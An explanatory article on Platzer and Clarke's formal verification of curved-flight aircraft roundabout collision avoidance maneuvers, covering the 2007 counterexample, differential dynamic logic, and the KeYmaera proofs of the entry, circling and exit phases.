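# Platzer and Clarke's 2009 proof that a curved aircraft collision avoidance maneuver is safe

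## The aircraft roundabout and the collision found in it

The flyable roundabout is a maneuver for keeping apart aircraft whose paths converge. The aircraft curve onto a shared circle, fly around it in the same direction, as cars do at a traffic circle, and leave when they can safely resume their courses. André Platzer and Edmund Clarke, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced it in *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2009), along with a largely automatic computer proof that aircraft flying it never come too close to one another. Two years earlier, they had shown that an older roundabout, which other researchers had partly checked, could steer two aircraft into each other.

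### Last-resort avoidance

Pilots and ground controllers normally notice a conflict early enough to route around it. Collision avoidance maneuvers are for the conflicts that both have missed, and by then there may be no time to predict trajectories or plan a new route by computer. Platzer and Clarke point to the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany, which killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. The aircraft collided tens of seconds after TCAS, the on-board collision warning system, signalled a traffic alert. Platzer and Clarke cite the accident only to show how little time a crew may have, so the maneuver must be shown to work beforehand.

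Aircraft also have fewer ways to avoid a collision than cars. They cannot brake and wait, because they have to keep a minimum speed, and changing thrust controls them less efficiently than turning. So the maneuver has to consist mainly of steering, and the aircraft have to coordinate it.

Two aircraft are too close when the distance between them is less than the protected zone, which in practice is at least 5 miles horizontally. A maneuver that lets them pass 4 miles apart therefore fails, even though they don't touch. Since the roundabout is a horizontal maneuver, researchers usually assume all the aircraft are at one altitude and consider only the horizontal distance.

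An aircraft's position and heading change continuously, but the decision to begin a maneuver, or to switch from one part of it to the next, takes effect at an instant. A system that combines continuous motion with discrete control decisions is called a hybrid system. Errors in such a system can come from the way the two interact. Even if each arc of a maneuver is safe on its own, a badly timed switch can still make two aircraft collide.

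### The roundabout of 1998

Claire Tomlin, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry, of the University of California at Berkeley, proposed the roundabout in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* (1998). They were writing about free flight, a planned system in which pilots would choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds instead of following fixed airways. Aircraft would then have to resolve many conflicts among themselves, coordinating over data links.

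Tomlin and colleagues sketched two maneuvers for a pair of aircraft. In one, both aircraft turn aside, fly straight, turn back and resume their courses. In the other, both switch from a "cruise" mode to a "circle" mode and back. They used a path-planning method from robotics to obtain a version for three aircraft, which they called Roundabout.

That paper analyzed only the first of these maneuvers in detail. Tomlin and colleagues treated the second aircraft as an opponent in a game and computed the starting positions from which it could force a loss of separation, whatever the first aircraft did. This is a demanding standard of safety, but the flight paths in the analysis were straight lines, and at each corner both aircraft changed heading by 45 degrees simultaneously and instantaneously.

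No aircraft can change its heading instantly. It has to follow a smooth curve, turning at a limited rate, and a maneuver is flyable if it consists only of such curves. Treating turns as instant is a harmless simplification over long distances, but not at close range. An aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour and turning by one degree per second traces a circle with a radius of about 8 miles, which is larger than the protected zone. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* (2008), a paper on sending avoidance advice to aircraft by data link, includes the turn rate for the same reason, since it matters once the turn radius is a significant fraction of the distance to the conflict. Platzer and Clarke likewise say that instant turns are a fair approximation only if the maneuver has a huge area of airspace to itself.

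Straight lines remained in use because they are much easier to analyze. Position is a linear function of time on a straight segment, but on a curve it involves sines and cosines, and questions about those generally fall outside the kinds of arithmetic that a computer can always decide.

### What earlier checks had covered

Clarke shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for pioneering model checking, an automated method that searches the states a design can reach for a bad one. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is a specific run of the system that violates a required property. Engineers use the method on computer chips, some with as many as 10¹²⁰ possible configurations. That number is still finite, whereas two aircraft can be in infinitely many relative positions, so anyone who wanted to model check a roundabout had to simplify it first.

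In *Modeling free flight with collision avoidance* (2001), Massink and De Francesco let the modelled aircraft choose freely among possible moves and searched the reachable states for the best trajectories. According to Platzer and Clarke's *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (2007), these models were purely discrete, either linearized or without timing. Massink and De Francesco worked mainly on the straight-line maneuver, treated the roundabout only coarsely, and did not investigate how large the resulting errors could be.

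Four years later, in *Guaranteed Termination in the Verification of LTL Properties*, Damm, Pinto and Ratschan (2005) presented a method for nonlinear systems that advance in discrete time steps. They proved that it always finishes on robust systems, roughly those where tiny disturbances do not change the answer, and argued that safety-critical controllers are robust. They first applied the method to a variant of an aircraft collision avoidance protocol but, as Platzer and Clarke note, showed safety only for a discrete roundabout in which the aircraft approach at right angles.

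In the simplified models behind these results, the roundabout seemed to work for aircraft meeting at 90 degrees. The results did not cover other angles, but aircraft in free flight can meet at any angle.

### The counterexample

In the summer of 2006 Platzer, then a doctoral student at the University of Oldenburg, was visiting Carnegie Mellon to work with Clarke. According to a 2010 Carnegie Mellon magazine article by Jennifer Bails, he had written a program for checking hybrid systems and wanted an easy test for it. He picked the roundabout because he believed it was sound, so when the program kept finding collisions between aircraft meeting at 45 degrees, he at first suspected his own code.

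Bails identifies the program as KeYmaera, the theorem prover that Platzer and Clarke later used for their 2009 proofs. In their 2007 paper, however, they attribute the counterexample to a "preliminary" model checker that works by successive approximation. Their account is more reliable because it is firsthand and was published within a year of the visit.

The model in that paper describes the second aircraft as seen from the first. Its position is (x, y), and φ is the angle between the two headings. With speeds v₁ and v₂ and angular velocities ω₁ and ω₂, the motion follows

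ẋ = −v₁ + v₂ cos φ + ω₁y,  ẏ = v₂ sin φ − ω₁x,  φ̇ = ω₂ − ω₁,

where the dots stand for rates of change. The state is unsafe when x² + y² < 5², that is, when the aircraft are less than 5 miles apart.

Both aircraft cruise in straight lines until the distance between them falls to a threshold α. Each then instantly turns by the same fixed angle θ, typically 90 degrees, and flies half a circle at the common angular velocity ω. Each then turns by θ again and resumes cruising in a straight line. The curved flight makes this model more realistic than the straight-line one, although the turns at either end of the half circle are still instantaneous.

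The model checker replaced the true motion with simpler functions, such as polynomials, whose error has a known limit. It enlarged the set of reachable positions by that error and tested whether the enlarged set touched the unsafe region. A collision in the enlarged set may be an artifact of the approximation, so the model checker refined the approximation and tried again. For every reasonable choice of α, ω and θ that Platzer and Clarke tried, the model checker produced a counterexample, the first after three refinements. The aircraft came within about 0.0016 miles (roughly 8 feet) of each other, which is a collision for two airliners.

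Platzer and Clarke print the colliding paths without explaining them, but elementary geometry shows how such a collision can happen. Suppose both aircraft fly at the same speed, so that their half circles have the same radius r, and θ is 90 degrees. An aircraft that turns right, flies half a circle to the left and turns right again ends up 2r further along its original line, with its original heading, so the maneuver only delays it.

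Suppose both aircraft are equally far from the point where their paths cross. If the paths cross at a right angle, that point is about 0.71α ahead of each aircraft when the maneuver starts. With the radius r equal to this distance, both aircraft circle the crossing point a quarter of a circle apart, always at distance α from each other. A drawing of this case makes the maneuver look safe. But if r stays the same and the headings differ by only about 41 degrees, the crossing point is about 1.41α ahead, which is 2r, and both aircraft reach it at the same moment after flying half a circle. At 45 degrees they miss each other by about 0.08α, which is less than a mile if they start the maneuver 10 miles apart.

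One unsafe run refutes a safety claim, but safe runs cannot prove it, however many there are. Platzer and Clarke proved a strict version of this in the same paper. Their result concerns a program that can only evaluate a motion, and its rates of change, at individual points. When the program declares the motion safe, it has checked finitely many points. Some other motion matches the first at all of them but enters the unsafe region in between, and the program would declare that one safe too. A known limit on how fast the motion can change removes this problem, because the motion can then change only slightly between closely spaced points. Finding that limit requires analyzing the equations, since sampling cannot establish it.

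### The repair of 2007

The collision happens because the aircraft turn by a fixed angle in every encounter, so Platzer and Clarke let the angle depend on where the aircraft are. When the distance between the aircraft falls to α, they compute the center m of a circle of radius α that passes through both their positions. The two aircraft and m then form an equilateral triangle. Each aircraft turns until its heading is tangent to the circle, both in the same rotational direction. There are two possible centers and two directions, and the aircraft choose the combination that requires the least turning. If they then fly around m at the same speed, they stay a distance α apart. They may also fly wider arcs than the circle, which does not bring them closer together.

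In the slides for their 2007 conference talk, Platzer and Clarke reported that there were no more counterexamples and that the angles were simple to calculate in flight. The lack of counterexamples was encouraging, but it did not prove the maneuver safe. Aircraft also could not fly the repaired maneuver, because they would have to switch instantly to a tangential heading at the start and back at the end. Platzer and Clarke left this for future work, which they listed as "full curve dynamics".

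### The publicity and the papers

Both the flaw and its correction existed only on paper. A 2009 Carnegie Mellon press release described the flaw as "since corrected", which could suggest that aircraft had been using a dangerous procedure and that someone had fixed it. According to Bails, the roundabout was "not yet implemented" a year later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering it for a long-term overhaul of the country's air traffic system, and Platzer had not yet heard that the agency had dropped it.

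Bails also writes that three published papers had shown the maneuver to be fail-safe. She does not name them, and the work of Tomlin, Massink, Damm and their colleagues does not support so strong a claim. Platzer's result is less surprising, though no less useful, given that earlier researchers had not claimed to cover every angle of approach.

The 2009 paper won the best paper award at that year's International Symposium on Formal Methods, as Symbolaris, the website of Platzer's project, also records. Its new contribution was a roundabout that aircraft could fly from beginning to end, with a proof of its safety in differential dynamic logic, a language Platzer had designed for reasoning about hybrid systems. Bails describes the paper as being about the flaws in the roundabout and their fix, but the counterexample and the first, unflyable fix date from 2007, and Platzer and Clarke cite them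 in the 2009 paper as previous work.

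## How circling aircraft are proved to stay apart

Platzer and Clarke began with a simplified maneuver, the instant-entry roundabout. The aircraft agree on a center, instantly switch to the velocities needed to circle it, and then fly curved paths around it. Real aircraft cannot change velocity instantly, but the simplification isolates the main question of whether aircraft circling a shared center keep their distance. The proof for the flyable roundabout relies on the answer.

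### The safety claim

In differential dynamic logic (dL), a description of a hybrid system takes the form of a hybrid program. It reads much like ordinary computer code, except that a step may leave a value open, or may let time pass while quantities change according to a differential equation, which gives their rates of change. The roundabout needs these kinds of step:

| Notation | Effect | Use in the roundabout |
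|---|---|---|
| x := θ | sets x to the value of θ instantly | jumping to a new velocity |
| x := ∗ | sets x to any real number | choosing a turn rate or a center |
| ?χ | lets the run continue only if χ is true | checking conditions in the flyable version |
| x′ = θ & χ | changes x at the rate θ for any length of time, as long as χ stays true | flying |
| α; β | runs α, then β | putting the phases in order |
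| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including zero | meeting one conflict after another |

dL adds two operators to ordinary statements about real numbers. The box, [α]φ, means that φ is true after every run of the program α. The diamond, ⟨α⟩φ, means that φ is true after at least one run. Researchers still use dL in this form: both *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) introduce it as the basis for their own safety proofs.

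Let x and y be the positions of two aircraft, and let S(p) stand for ‖x − y‖² ≥ p², which means that they are at least the protected zone p apart. Platzer and Clarke call the instant-entry roundabout NTRM, and their safety claim for it is

S(p) → [NTRM] S(p).

The property to be proved is that if the aircraft start at least p apart, they are at least p apart after every run of the maneuver, whatever choices they make and however long they fly. Because p has no fixed value, one proof covers every distance, including 5 miles.

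If the aircraft are apart after every run of the hybrid program, they are also apart at every moment of flight. Flight in the program can stop after any length of time, so for every moment of every flight, some run ends with the aircraft in the positions they have at that moment.

A box claim covers only runs that pass all their tests, so a program whose tests always fail satisfies every safety claim. Proving a diamond claim guards against this because it requires showing that a suitable run exists.

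### Flight equations without angles

The usual way to describe a turning aircraft is by its speed v and its heading ϑ:

x₁′ = v cos ϑ,  x₂′ = v sin ϑ,  ϑ′ = ω.

Here ω is the angular velocity, or turn rate. The obvious way to check safety is to solve these equations, obtain each position as a function of time, and ask whether the distance is at least p at every time t. For a constant turn rate, the first coordinate is

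x₁(t) = x₁ + (d₁ sin ωt − d₂(1 − cos ωt)) / ω,

where d₁ and d₂ are the components of the initial velocity. The formula breaks down at ω = 0, which is straight flight. When Platzer and Clarke had the software Mathematica solve the equations for the relative position of two aircraft, it returned several lines of sines and cosines with the same defect.

The sines also mean that no general algorithm can decide all safety questions of this kind. Sine is zero at evenly spaced points, so formulas that combine "for all t" with sines can express facts about whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those. A mathematician might still settle the particular question about two aircraft by hand, but an automatic prover needs a method that works without such insight.

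Platzer and Clarke avoid the problem by replacing speed and heading with a velocity vector, d = (v cos ϑ, v sin ϑ). Differentiating its first component gives −v sin ϑ · ω, which is −ωd₂, and differentiating the second gives ωd₁. If d⊥ = (−d₂, d₁) denotes d turned 90 degrees to the left, the flight equations become

x′ = d,  d′ = ωd⊥.

The position changes at the rate d, and d itself rotates at the rate ω. The second aircraft, at y with velocity e and turn rate ϱ, follows y′ = e and e′ = ϱe⊥. The solutions are as complicated as before, but the equations now contain only addition and multiplication, so a method that uses them without solving them doesn't have to handle sines.

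### Reasoning from rates of change

A differential invariant is a property that a prover can show stays true throughout a motion by checking only rates of change. An equation a = b stays true if it holds at the start and a and b always change at the same rate. An inequality a ≥ b stays true if it holds at the start and a never changes at a lower rate than b. The prover calculates the rates with the rules of differentiation and replaces x′, d′ and so on with the right-hand sides of the flight equations. This leaves a statement about polynomials that doesn't involve derivatives or time.

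Platzer uses this method in the lecture slides *Differential-algebraic Dynamic Logic & Differential Induction* to show that turning does not change an aircraft's speed. The claim is that d₁² + d₂² = v² stays true. The right-hand side is constant, and the left-hand side changes at the rate 2d₁(−ωd₂) + 2d₂(ωd₁), which is zero for all values of d₁, d₂ and ω. The result therefore holds even if the pilot keeps changing the turn rate ω.

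The method resembles ordinary induction, where one assumes a statement for one step and proves it for the next. But assuming the property while checking its rate of change can make a false claim seem proved, as Doyen, Frehse and colleagues show in *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2018). Suppose x starts at 0 and grows at the rate 1, and the claim is that x² ≤ 0 stays true. The rate of change of x² is 2x. If one assumes x² ≤ 0, then x must be 0 and so is the rate, which seems to prove the claim. The claim is false because x immediately rises above 0, which makes x² positive.

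Once a property is proved, it can be used to prove the next. In 2008 Platzer and Clarke published an algorithm that automates this. It looks for candidate properties of limited complexity, proves those it can, and assumes them in the next round, until the proved properties rule out every unsafe state. Some true properties need further techniques. For example, a positive quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size (x′ = −x) never reaches zero, but "x > 0" is not a differential invariant, because x's rate of change is negative. A prover can handle this case by adding an auxiliary variable with its own differential equation. According to Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, dL with such extensions can prove every true algebraic invariant of a differential equation.

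### Why the distance stays constant

The claim that two aircraft stay at least p apart is not a differential invariant by itself. The squared distance changes at the rate 2(x − y)·(d − e), and for arbitrary velocities this can be negative. The proof first needs a property that ties the velocities to the positions. This is the tangential configuration:

d = ω(x − c)⊥,  e = ω(y − c)⊥.

While they circle, both aircraft turn at the same rate ω around a fixed center c. Each aircraft's velocity is at right angles to the line from c to the aircraft, and its speed is |ω| times its distance from c.

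The aircraft stay in this configuration as they fly. In the first equation, the left-hand side d changes at the rate ωd⊥, by the flight equations. On the right-hand side, only x changes, at the rate d, so that side also changes at the rate ωd⊥. The two sides start equal and change at the same rate, so they stay equal. The same calculation works for e and y.

The prover can now use the configuration as an established fact. Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates the center:

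d − e = ω(x − c)⊥ − ω(y − c)⊥ = ω(x − y)⊥.

So the relative velocity is always perpendicular to the line between the aircraft. The squared distance then changes at the rate

2(x − y)·(d − e) = 2ω(x − y)·(x − y)⊥ = 0,

because the product of any vector (u₁, u₂) with (−u₂, u₁) is −u₁u₂ + u₂u₁ = 0. The distance never changes, so if it was at least p when the aircraft began circling, it still is.

For example, if the center is (0, 0), ω = 1, and the aircraft are at x = (3, 0) and y = (0, 4), then they are 5 apart. Their velocities are d = (0, 3) and e = (−4, 0), so x − y = (3, −4) and d − e = (4, 3), and the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0. After a quarter turn the aircraft are at (0, 3) and (−4, 0), still 5 apart. They fly circles of different sizes but go around together, like two marks on a turntable. If the second aircraft flew the opposite way, with e = (4, 0), the dot product would be −24, and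 the aircraft would initially approach each other at 4.8 units of distance per unit of time.

The proof of the instant-entry maneuver predates the 2009 paper. Platzer verified the tangential roundabout in *Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Logic for Differential-Algebraic Programs*, which appeared online in 2008. To his knowledge, this was the first formal proof that an aircraft maneuver with curved flight is safe without a time limit.

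### The whole loop

The instant-entry roundabout is a loop of four phases:

1. **Free flight.** Each aircraft repeatedly picks any turn rate and flies with it for any length of time, as long as S(p) holds.
2. **Agreement.** The aircraft settle on a common turn rate ω and a center c. The program allows any values.
3. **Entry.** The velocities jump to d := ω(x − c)⊥ and e := ω(y − c)⊥, which puts the aircraft in the tangential configuration.
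4. **Circling.** Both aircraft follow the flight equations with turn rate ω for any length of time.

To prove the claim for any number of passes through the loop, it is enough to show that one pass preserves S(p). Agreement changes only ω and c, and entry changes only the velocities, so neither affects the distance between the aircraft. Circling keeps that distance constant. There is no separate exit phase because the next pass begins with free flight.

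Free flight preserves S(p) only because the program requires it to end, at the latest, when the distance between the aircraft has fallen to p. The proof therefore assumes that the aircraft notice the conflict in time and start the maneuver, and it guarantees their separation from then on.

Allowing any center and any turn rate makes the result very general. Whatever method the aircraft use to negotiate, the proof covers the outcome.

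The same freedom lets the entry step change an aircraft's speed as well as its heading, which makes the step less realistic than the phrase "instant turn" suggests. The new speed is |ω| times the aircraft's distance from the center, regardless of its previous speed. In the numerical example, the aircraft begin circling at speeds 3 and 4 even if both had been flying at speed 10. The program even allows ω = 0, which leaves them motionless in the air. Including such impossible runs doesn't weaken the safety result, because it holds for the realistic runs too. But the result does not show that aircraft can always find a center that lets them keep their speeds. For instance, two aircraft flying at the same speed v need a center at distance v/|ω| from both, and there is none if they are more than 2v/|ω| apart.

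### Runs with up to five aircraft

Platzer and Clarke carried out the proof in KeYmaera for two to five aircraft. Every pair must stay at least p apart, so n aircraft give n(n − 1)/2 distances to check.

| Aircraft | Pairs | Dimensions | Proof steps | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 197 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 342 | 253.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 23 | 520 | 382.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 28 | 735 | 1,882.9 |

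The dimensions are the quantities that describe the system. Each additional aircraft adds five: two for its position, two for its velocity and one for its turn rate. All four proofs ran without human help on a 2.6 GHz processor with 4 GB of memory, and the longest took about half an hour. From two aircraft to five, the number of steps less than quadrupled while the time rose about 180-fold, so most of the added time came from harder steps.

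The pairwise argument works on paper for any number of aircraft because each pair obeys the same equations. But KeYmaera required a separate proof for each number of aircraft, and Platzer and Clarke stopped at five.

### Trust in the prover

Many of the steps end in a statement about all real numbers, such as "2d₁(−ωd₂) + 2d₂(ωd₁) = 0 for all d₁, d₂ and ω". KeYmaera decides these statements by quantifier elimination, which turns a formula containing "for all" or "there is" into an equivalent one without them. For example, it can turn "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" into "b² − 4c ≥ 0". If "for all" or "there is" applies to every variable in the original formula, the result is either true or false. The procedure works for every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities, but it can be very slow when there are many variables.

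The decision procedure involves no rounding, unlike a numerical calculation, but a programming error in it could still make KeYmaera accept a false statement. Platzer and Clarke acknowledge this by calling their approach formally sound "assuming sound elementary decision procedures". Trusting the proof also requires trusting the rules of dL and the program that applies them.

Later work has reduced how much readers must take on trust. KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X, has a small core that contains the axioms of dL, and the rest of the program must build its proofs through that core. An error elsewhere may make a proof fail, but it shouldn't let the program prove a false statement. The axioms themselves could be wrong, and *Formally verified differential dynamic logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) addresses that possibility with a machine-checked proof that the logic is sound.

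None of this ensures that the program in the prover is the one Platzer and Clarke meant to check. For example, the technical report that accompanies the 2009 paper prints a model for five aircraft that mistakenly swaps the coordinates y₁ and y₂ in the second aircraft's entry step. Aircraft following the printed version could collide, so a sound prover could not have verified it. The error is presumably only in the printout, but a reader who wants to know what Platzer and Clarke proved has to look at the file they gave to KeYmaera.

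### Simulation and geometric proofs

Most researchers who designed avoidance maneuvers tested them by numerical simulation. In 2007, Inseok Hwang, Jegyom Kim and Claire Tomlin simulated a straight-line maneuver that relies on complicated trigonometric optimization. They used random starting positions and supported the results with informal arguments. A simulation tests only the chosen starting positions for a limited time, and rounding errors can affect its results. The KeYmaera proof covers infinitely many starting positions and flights of any duration.

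Simulation is far less restrictive than proof, though. It can handle maneuvers that involve trigonometry, optimization or detailed aircraft behavior, and the researcher doesn't have to find an invariant. Hwang and his colleagues also gave examples in which small disturbances changed the maneuver's decisions only slightly, and Platzer and Clarke name a formal version of that study as future work. Doyen and colleagues, including Platzer, recommend KeYmaera for systems with open parameters and consider simulation more appropriate for examining a single numerical state.

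The proofs most similar to Platzer and Clarke's are geometric. In *Provably safe coordinated strategy for distributed conflict resolution* (2005), Gilles Dowek, César Muñoz and Víctor Carreño used PVS, a general-purpose proof assistant, to prove a straight-line maneuver safe. In 2007, André Galdino, Muñoz and Mauricio Ayala-Rincón verified an algorithm that also brings the aircraft back on course. These proofs are as rigorous as Platzer and Clarke's, and the second also shows that the chosen maneuver is optimal, which Platzer and Clarke do not attempt. But they concern lines in a two-dimensional plane, and don't show that an aircraft under the controller's command follows those lines. Platzer and Clarke don't need this extra step because they start from the flight equations, and their proofs also need much less manual work.

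Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) later combined the two approaches. In *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, they built dL into PVS and proved each of dL's rules as a theorem. Their running example is an aircraft that turns along a circle and then flies straight. Users of this version can combine dL with the sines and cosines already defined in PVS. They can also reason about an unspecified number of aircraft, whereas KeYmaera needed separate proofs for two, three, four and five.

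## Entering and leaving the circle safely

The flyable roundabout, which Platzer and Clarke call FTRM, replaces the instant entry with a curve and adds a straight exit. The distance between the aircraft can change while they fly the entry curve, so this phase needs its own proof.

### The entry curve

Let r be the radius of the circle the aircraft are about to join. Each aircraft begins its entry at distance √3·r from the circle's center c, flying straight toward c at speed v. From there it turns right at the rate −ω, where ω = v/r, so it follows an arc of radius r. The center of this arc is the anchor point h, which lies at distance r to the right of the aircraft's starting position. The lines from that position to c and to h form a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance from h to c is √(3r² + r²) = 2r.

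Two circles of radius r whose centers are 2r apart touch at one point, halfway between the centers. The aircraft reaches this point after turning through 60 degrees. It is then heading in exactly the direction needed to circle c to the left, just as the teeth of two meshing gears move the same way where they touch, although the gears turn in opposite directions. The aircraft switches to a left turn at the rate ω, which puts it in the tangential configuration.

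KeYmaera proved that an aircraft flying this arc is in the tangential configuration when its distance from c falls to r. It also proved that a suitable anchor point always exists, so the first result does not assume an impossible starting position.

The heading changes continuously along the whole path, so the path is flyable in Platzer and Clarke's sense. The turn rate, however, jumps from 0 to −ω at the start of the entry, from −ω to ω where the circles touch, and from ω to 0 at the exit. An airliner turns by banking and needs a few seconds to roll from one side to the other. The model leaves out this delay, so a real aircraft would fly a slightly different curve.

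Sixty degrees is a sixth of a circle, so the arc is πr/3 long and the entry takes

T = πr/(3v).

KeYmaera proved that the aircraft stays at distance r from h and that its speed is constant. Platzer and Clarke worked out the 60-degree angle from the geometry themselves. Because the prover's arithmetic cannot define π exactly, they replaced it with a slightly larger number, such as 3.15. The proof still holds because T only has to be an upper limit.

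### Far separation

Platzer and Clarke show that two aircraft stay apart during the entry by bounding how far each can travel, which is cruder than comparing their arcs. An aircraft whose speed is at most b travels no further than bT in time T, so two aircraft can get at most 2bT closer. If they start at least p + 2bT apart, they stay at least p apart until time T, however they turn. At speed b = v, the distance 2bT is 2πr/3.

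The far separation, which is the distance at which the proof requires the maneuver to begin, is larger by a factor of √2:

f = √2(p + 2πr/3).

The factor of √2 comes from using a simpler distance measure. The ordinary distance between two points involves squares, which make the prover's arithmetic harder, so Platzer and Clarke replaced it with the larger of the two gaps along the coordinate axes. If one aircraft is 3 miles east and 4 miles north of the other, the ordinary distance is 5 miles and the simplified distance is 4. The simplified distance is never more than the ordinary one, but it can be smaller by a factor of up to √2, when the two gaps are equal. The aircraft must therefore start at an ordinary distance of √2(p + 2bT) to guarantee a simplified distance of p + 2bT.

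### Agreeing on a center

In the agreement phase, the program picks any center c and any radius r, then checks that both aircraft are at distance √3·r from c, flying toward it, and at least f apart. The program then sets the turn rate to match r and the aircraft's speed.

The safety claim assumes that the aircraft fly at the same speed. Two aircraft that pass the tests would therefore reach the circle's center, c, at the same moment and collide if neither turned. The circle's radius is each aircraft's distance from c at the start of the maneuver, divided by √3, so an earlier start gives a larger circle.

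The test for far separation is needed because f depends on r, and each pass through the loop can choose a new radius. A larger circle takes longer to enter, so it may require more distance than the aircraft have, even though the model ends free flight before they are closer than the old value of f and no time passes during agreement.

KeYmaera proved that every choice that passes the tests meets the entry conditions of both aircraft. It also proved that aircraft on an exact collision course always have such a choice, but that proof did not include the test for far separation.

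### A head-on encounter

The figures here come from applying Platzer and Clarke's formulas to two aircraft flying straight at each other, with p = 5 miles. They do not work through a numerical case.

Each aircraft starts at distance √3·r from the center, on opposite sides, so they are 2√3·r apart. The test requires

2√3·r ≥ √2(5 + 2πr/3).

The left side is about 3.46r and the right side is about 7.07 + 2.96r, so r must be at least 14.1 miles. Without the factor √2, 3.65 miles would be enough.

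An even smaller radius is enough for the actual paths. Both aircraft turn right at the same rate, so they remain on opposite sides of c. Each aircraft's distance from c falls from √3·r to r, so the distance between them falls from 2√3·r to 2r. A radius of 2.5 miles therefore keeps them at least 5 miles apart.

| Condition | Smallest radius (miles) | Distance apart at start (miles) | Time before collision at 500 mph each (seconds) |
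|---|---|---|---|
| Proved, with √2 | 14.1 | 48.8 | 176 |
| Same estimate, without √2 | 3.65 | 12.6 | 46 |
| Actual symmetric paths | 2.5 | 8.7 | 31 |

The proved condition requires the aircraft to begin a last-resort maneuver almost three minutes before they would collide, and they then stay at least 28 miles apart. The estimate is so cautious because it allows for both aircraft flying directly at each other throughout the entry, when they are actually turning aside.

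The smaller radii may not be practical either. At 500 miles per hour, flying a circle with a radius of 2.5 miles requires turning at more than 3 degrees per second, three times the rate for a radius of about 8 miles. The model sets no upper limit on the turn rate.

### The angle limit

Let γ be the angle between the two headings, so that γ is 180 degrees in a head-on encounter. The aircraft then start 2√3·r·sin(γ/2) apart, and the test becomes

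2√3·r·sin(γ/2) ≥ √2(p + 2πr/3).

Both sides grow with r. If the left side grows no faster than the right, no radius passes the test for any positive p. The technical report gives the limit for γ as 117.5 degrees, above which a suitable radius exists for every p. Without the factor √2, the limit would be 74.4 degrees.

The agreement test has no solution when aircraft meet at a right angle, where the old roundabout had seemed to work, or at 45 degrees, where it failed. The hybrid program has no run in which such aircraft enter the roundabout, so the safety claim doesn't cover them. In the model the run ends, but real aircraft would keep flying toward each other.

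The maneuver would work at these angles. Both aircraft fly the same curve, one rotated by γ around c relative to the other, so they never get closer than 2r·sin(γ/2). At 45 degrees, a radius of about 6.5 miles keeps them 5 miles apart. The limit therefore comes from the cautious estimate. A proof that used the symmetry of the two paths could probably avoid it, but would cover only symmetric entries, while the estimate covers any curves flown at limited speed.

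Platzer and Clarke present the collision point as one of several possible centers for the circle. They write that other choices would suit aircraft in asymmetric positions but are "computationally more involved". They also expect the proof structure to work for near conflicts, in which the flight paths cross in a wider region instead of at one point. This is reasonable, since the separation estimate doesn't depend on where the center is. But each new choice of center needs its own proof that both aircraft can reach the circle in time, and Platzer and Clarke listed other entry procedures as future work when they presented the paper.

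### Leaving the circle

An aircraft circles until the straight line ahead of it meets its original course, then flies straight. The line first meets the course just after the aircraft has flown 60 degrees around the circle, when the left turn has undone the right turn and the aircraft is back on its original heading. In the head-on example, the two aircraft are passing each other at this moment, each displaced by r to the right of its original course.

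The exit must keep the aircraft at least p apart and eventually return them to the far separation that the next entry requires. Platzer and Clarke assume that aircraft that enter simultaneously also exit simultaneously. KeYmaera proved that the exit paths of two aircraft on the same circle never cross. This is because exactly two tangents to a circle pass through any point outside it, and an aircraft circling to the left can fly out to that point along only one of them. The exit paths of two aircraft leaving from different places therefore cannot share a point. This argument requires a shared radius, because exit paths from circles of different sizes around the same center can cross.

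Platzer and Clarke then appeal to a principle that is false in general, namely that aircraft whose straight paths never cross cannot get closer than they were at the start. For example, two aircraft flying toward each other on parallel paths one mile apart will pass one mile from each other, however far apart they begin.

The conclusion about the exit is still true, and the tangential configuration gives a direct proof. Let u = x − y be the relative position at the moment of exit and w = d − e the relative velocity. As in the proof for circling, w = ωu⊥, so u and w are perpendicular. After the aircraft have flown straight for time t, the square of their distance is

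‖u + tw‖² = ‖u‖² + t²‖w‖² = ‖u‖²(1 + ω²t²).

The distance between the aircraft never falls below its initial value and grows without limit, so they stay at least p apart and eventually get as far apart as the next entry requires. This calculation holds even if the paths cross or the radii differ.

### Joining the phases

Each phase must leave the aircraft in a state from which the next phase is safe. Platzer and Clarke name four conditions in their conference slides. "Safe" means the aircraft are at least p apart, and "far" means they are at least f apart. "Compatible" means the center and radius suit both aircraft, and "tangential" means the aircraft are in the tangential configuration.

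| Phase | Condition before | Condition after |
|---|---|---|
| Free flight | far | far |
| Agreement | far | far and compatible |
| Entry | far and compatible | safe and tangential |
| Circling | safe and tangential | safe and tangential |
| Exit | safe and tangential | safe and far |

The last condition is the one that free flight starts from, so the chain closes and the aircraft can repeat the maneuver any number of times. Platzer and Clarke state the result as Theorem 1. If two aircraft have equal speeds, r is positive and they start at least f apart, then

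[FTRM∗] S(p),

which means that they are at least p apart after any number of passes through the maneuver.

Taken literally, the formula guarantees separation only at the end of each run. Every pass through FTRM ends with a test that the aircraft are at least f apart, so any completed pass would satisfy S(p), even if the aircraft had come too close halfway through. In the instant-entry version, by contrast, a run can end at any moment of the circling. The proof that the flyable maneuver is safe throughout depends on the results for the separate phases, which cover every moment of entry, circling and exit.

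Theorem 1 also covers roundabouts with a different entry procedure. The new entry must keep the aircraft at least p apart until some time T, when they must be in the tangential configuration. The results for circling and exit then apply unchanged, so a designer who wants a gentler entry has to prove only that it meets these conditions. The published paper states this requirement for the entry, but the technical report mistakenly names the agreement phase instead.

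### The computer proofs

Platzer and Clarke's table of results has 11 rows besides the four runs for the instant-entry roundabout. One shows that the speed stays constant, five concern the entry, three the agreement and two the exit. Together the proofs took about four and a half minutes and 1,049 steps.

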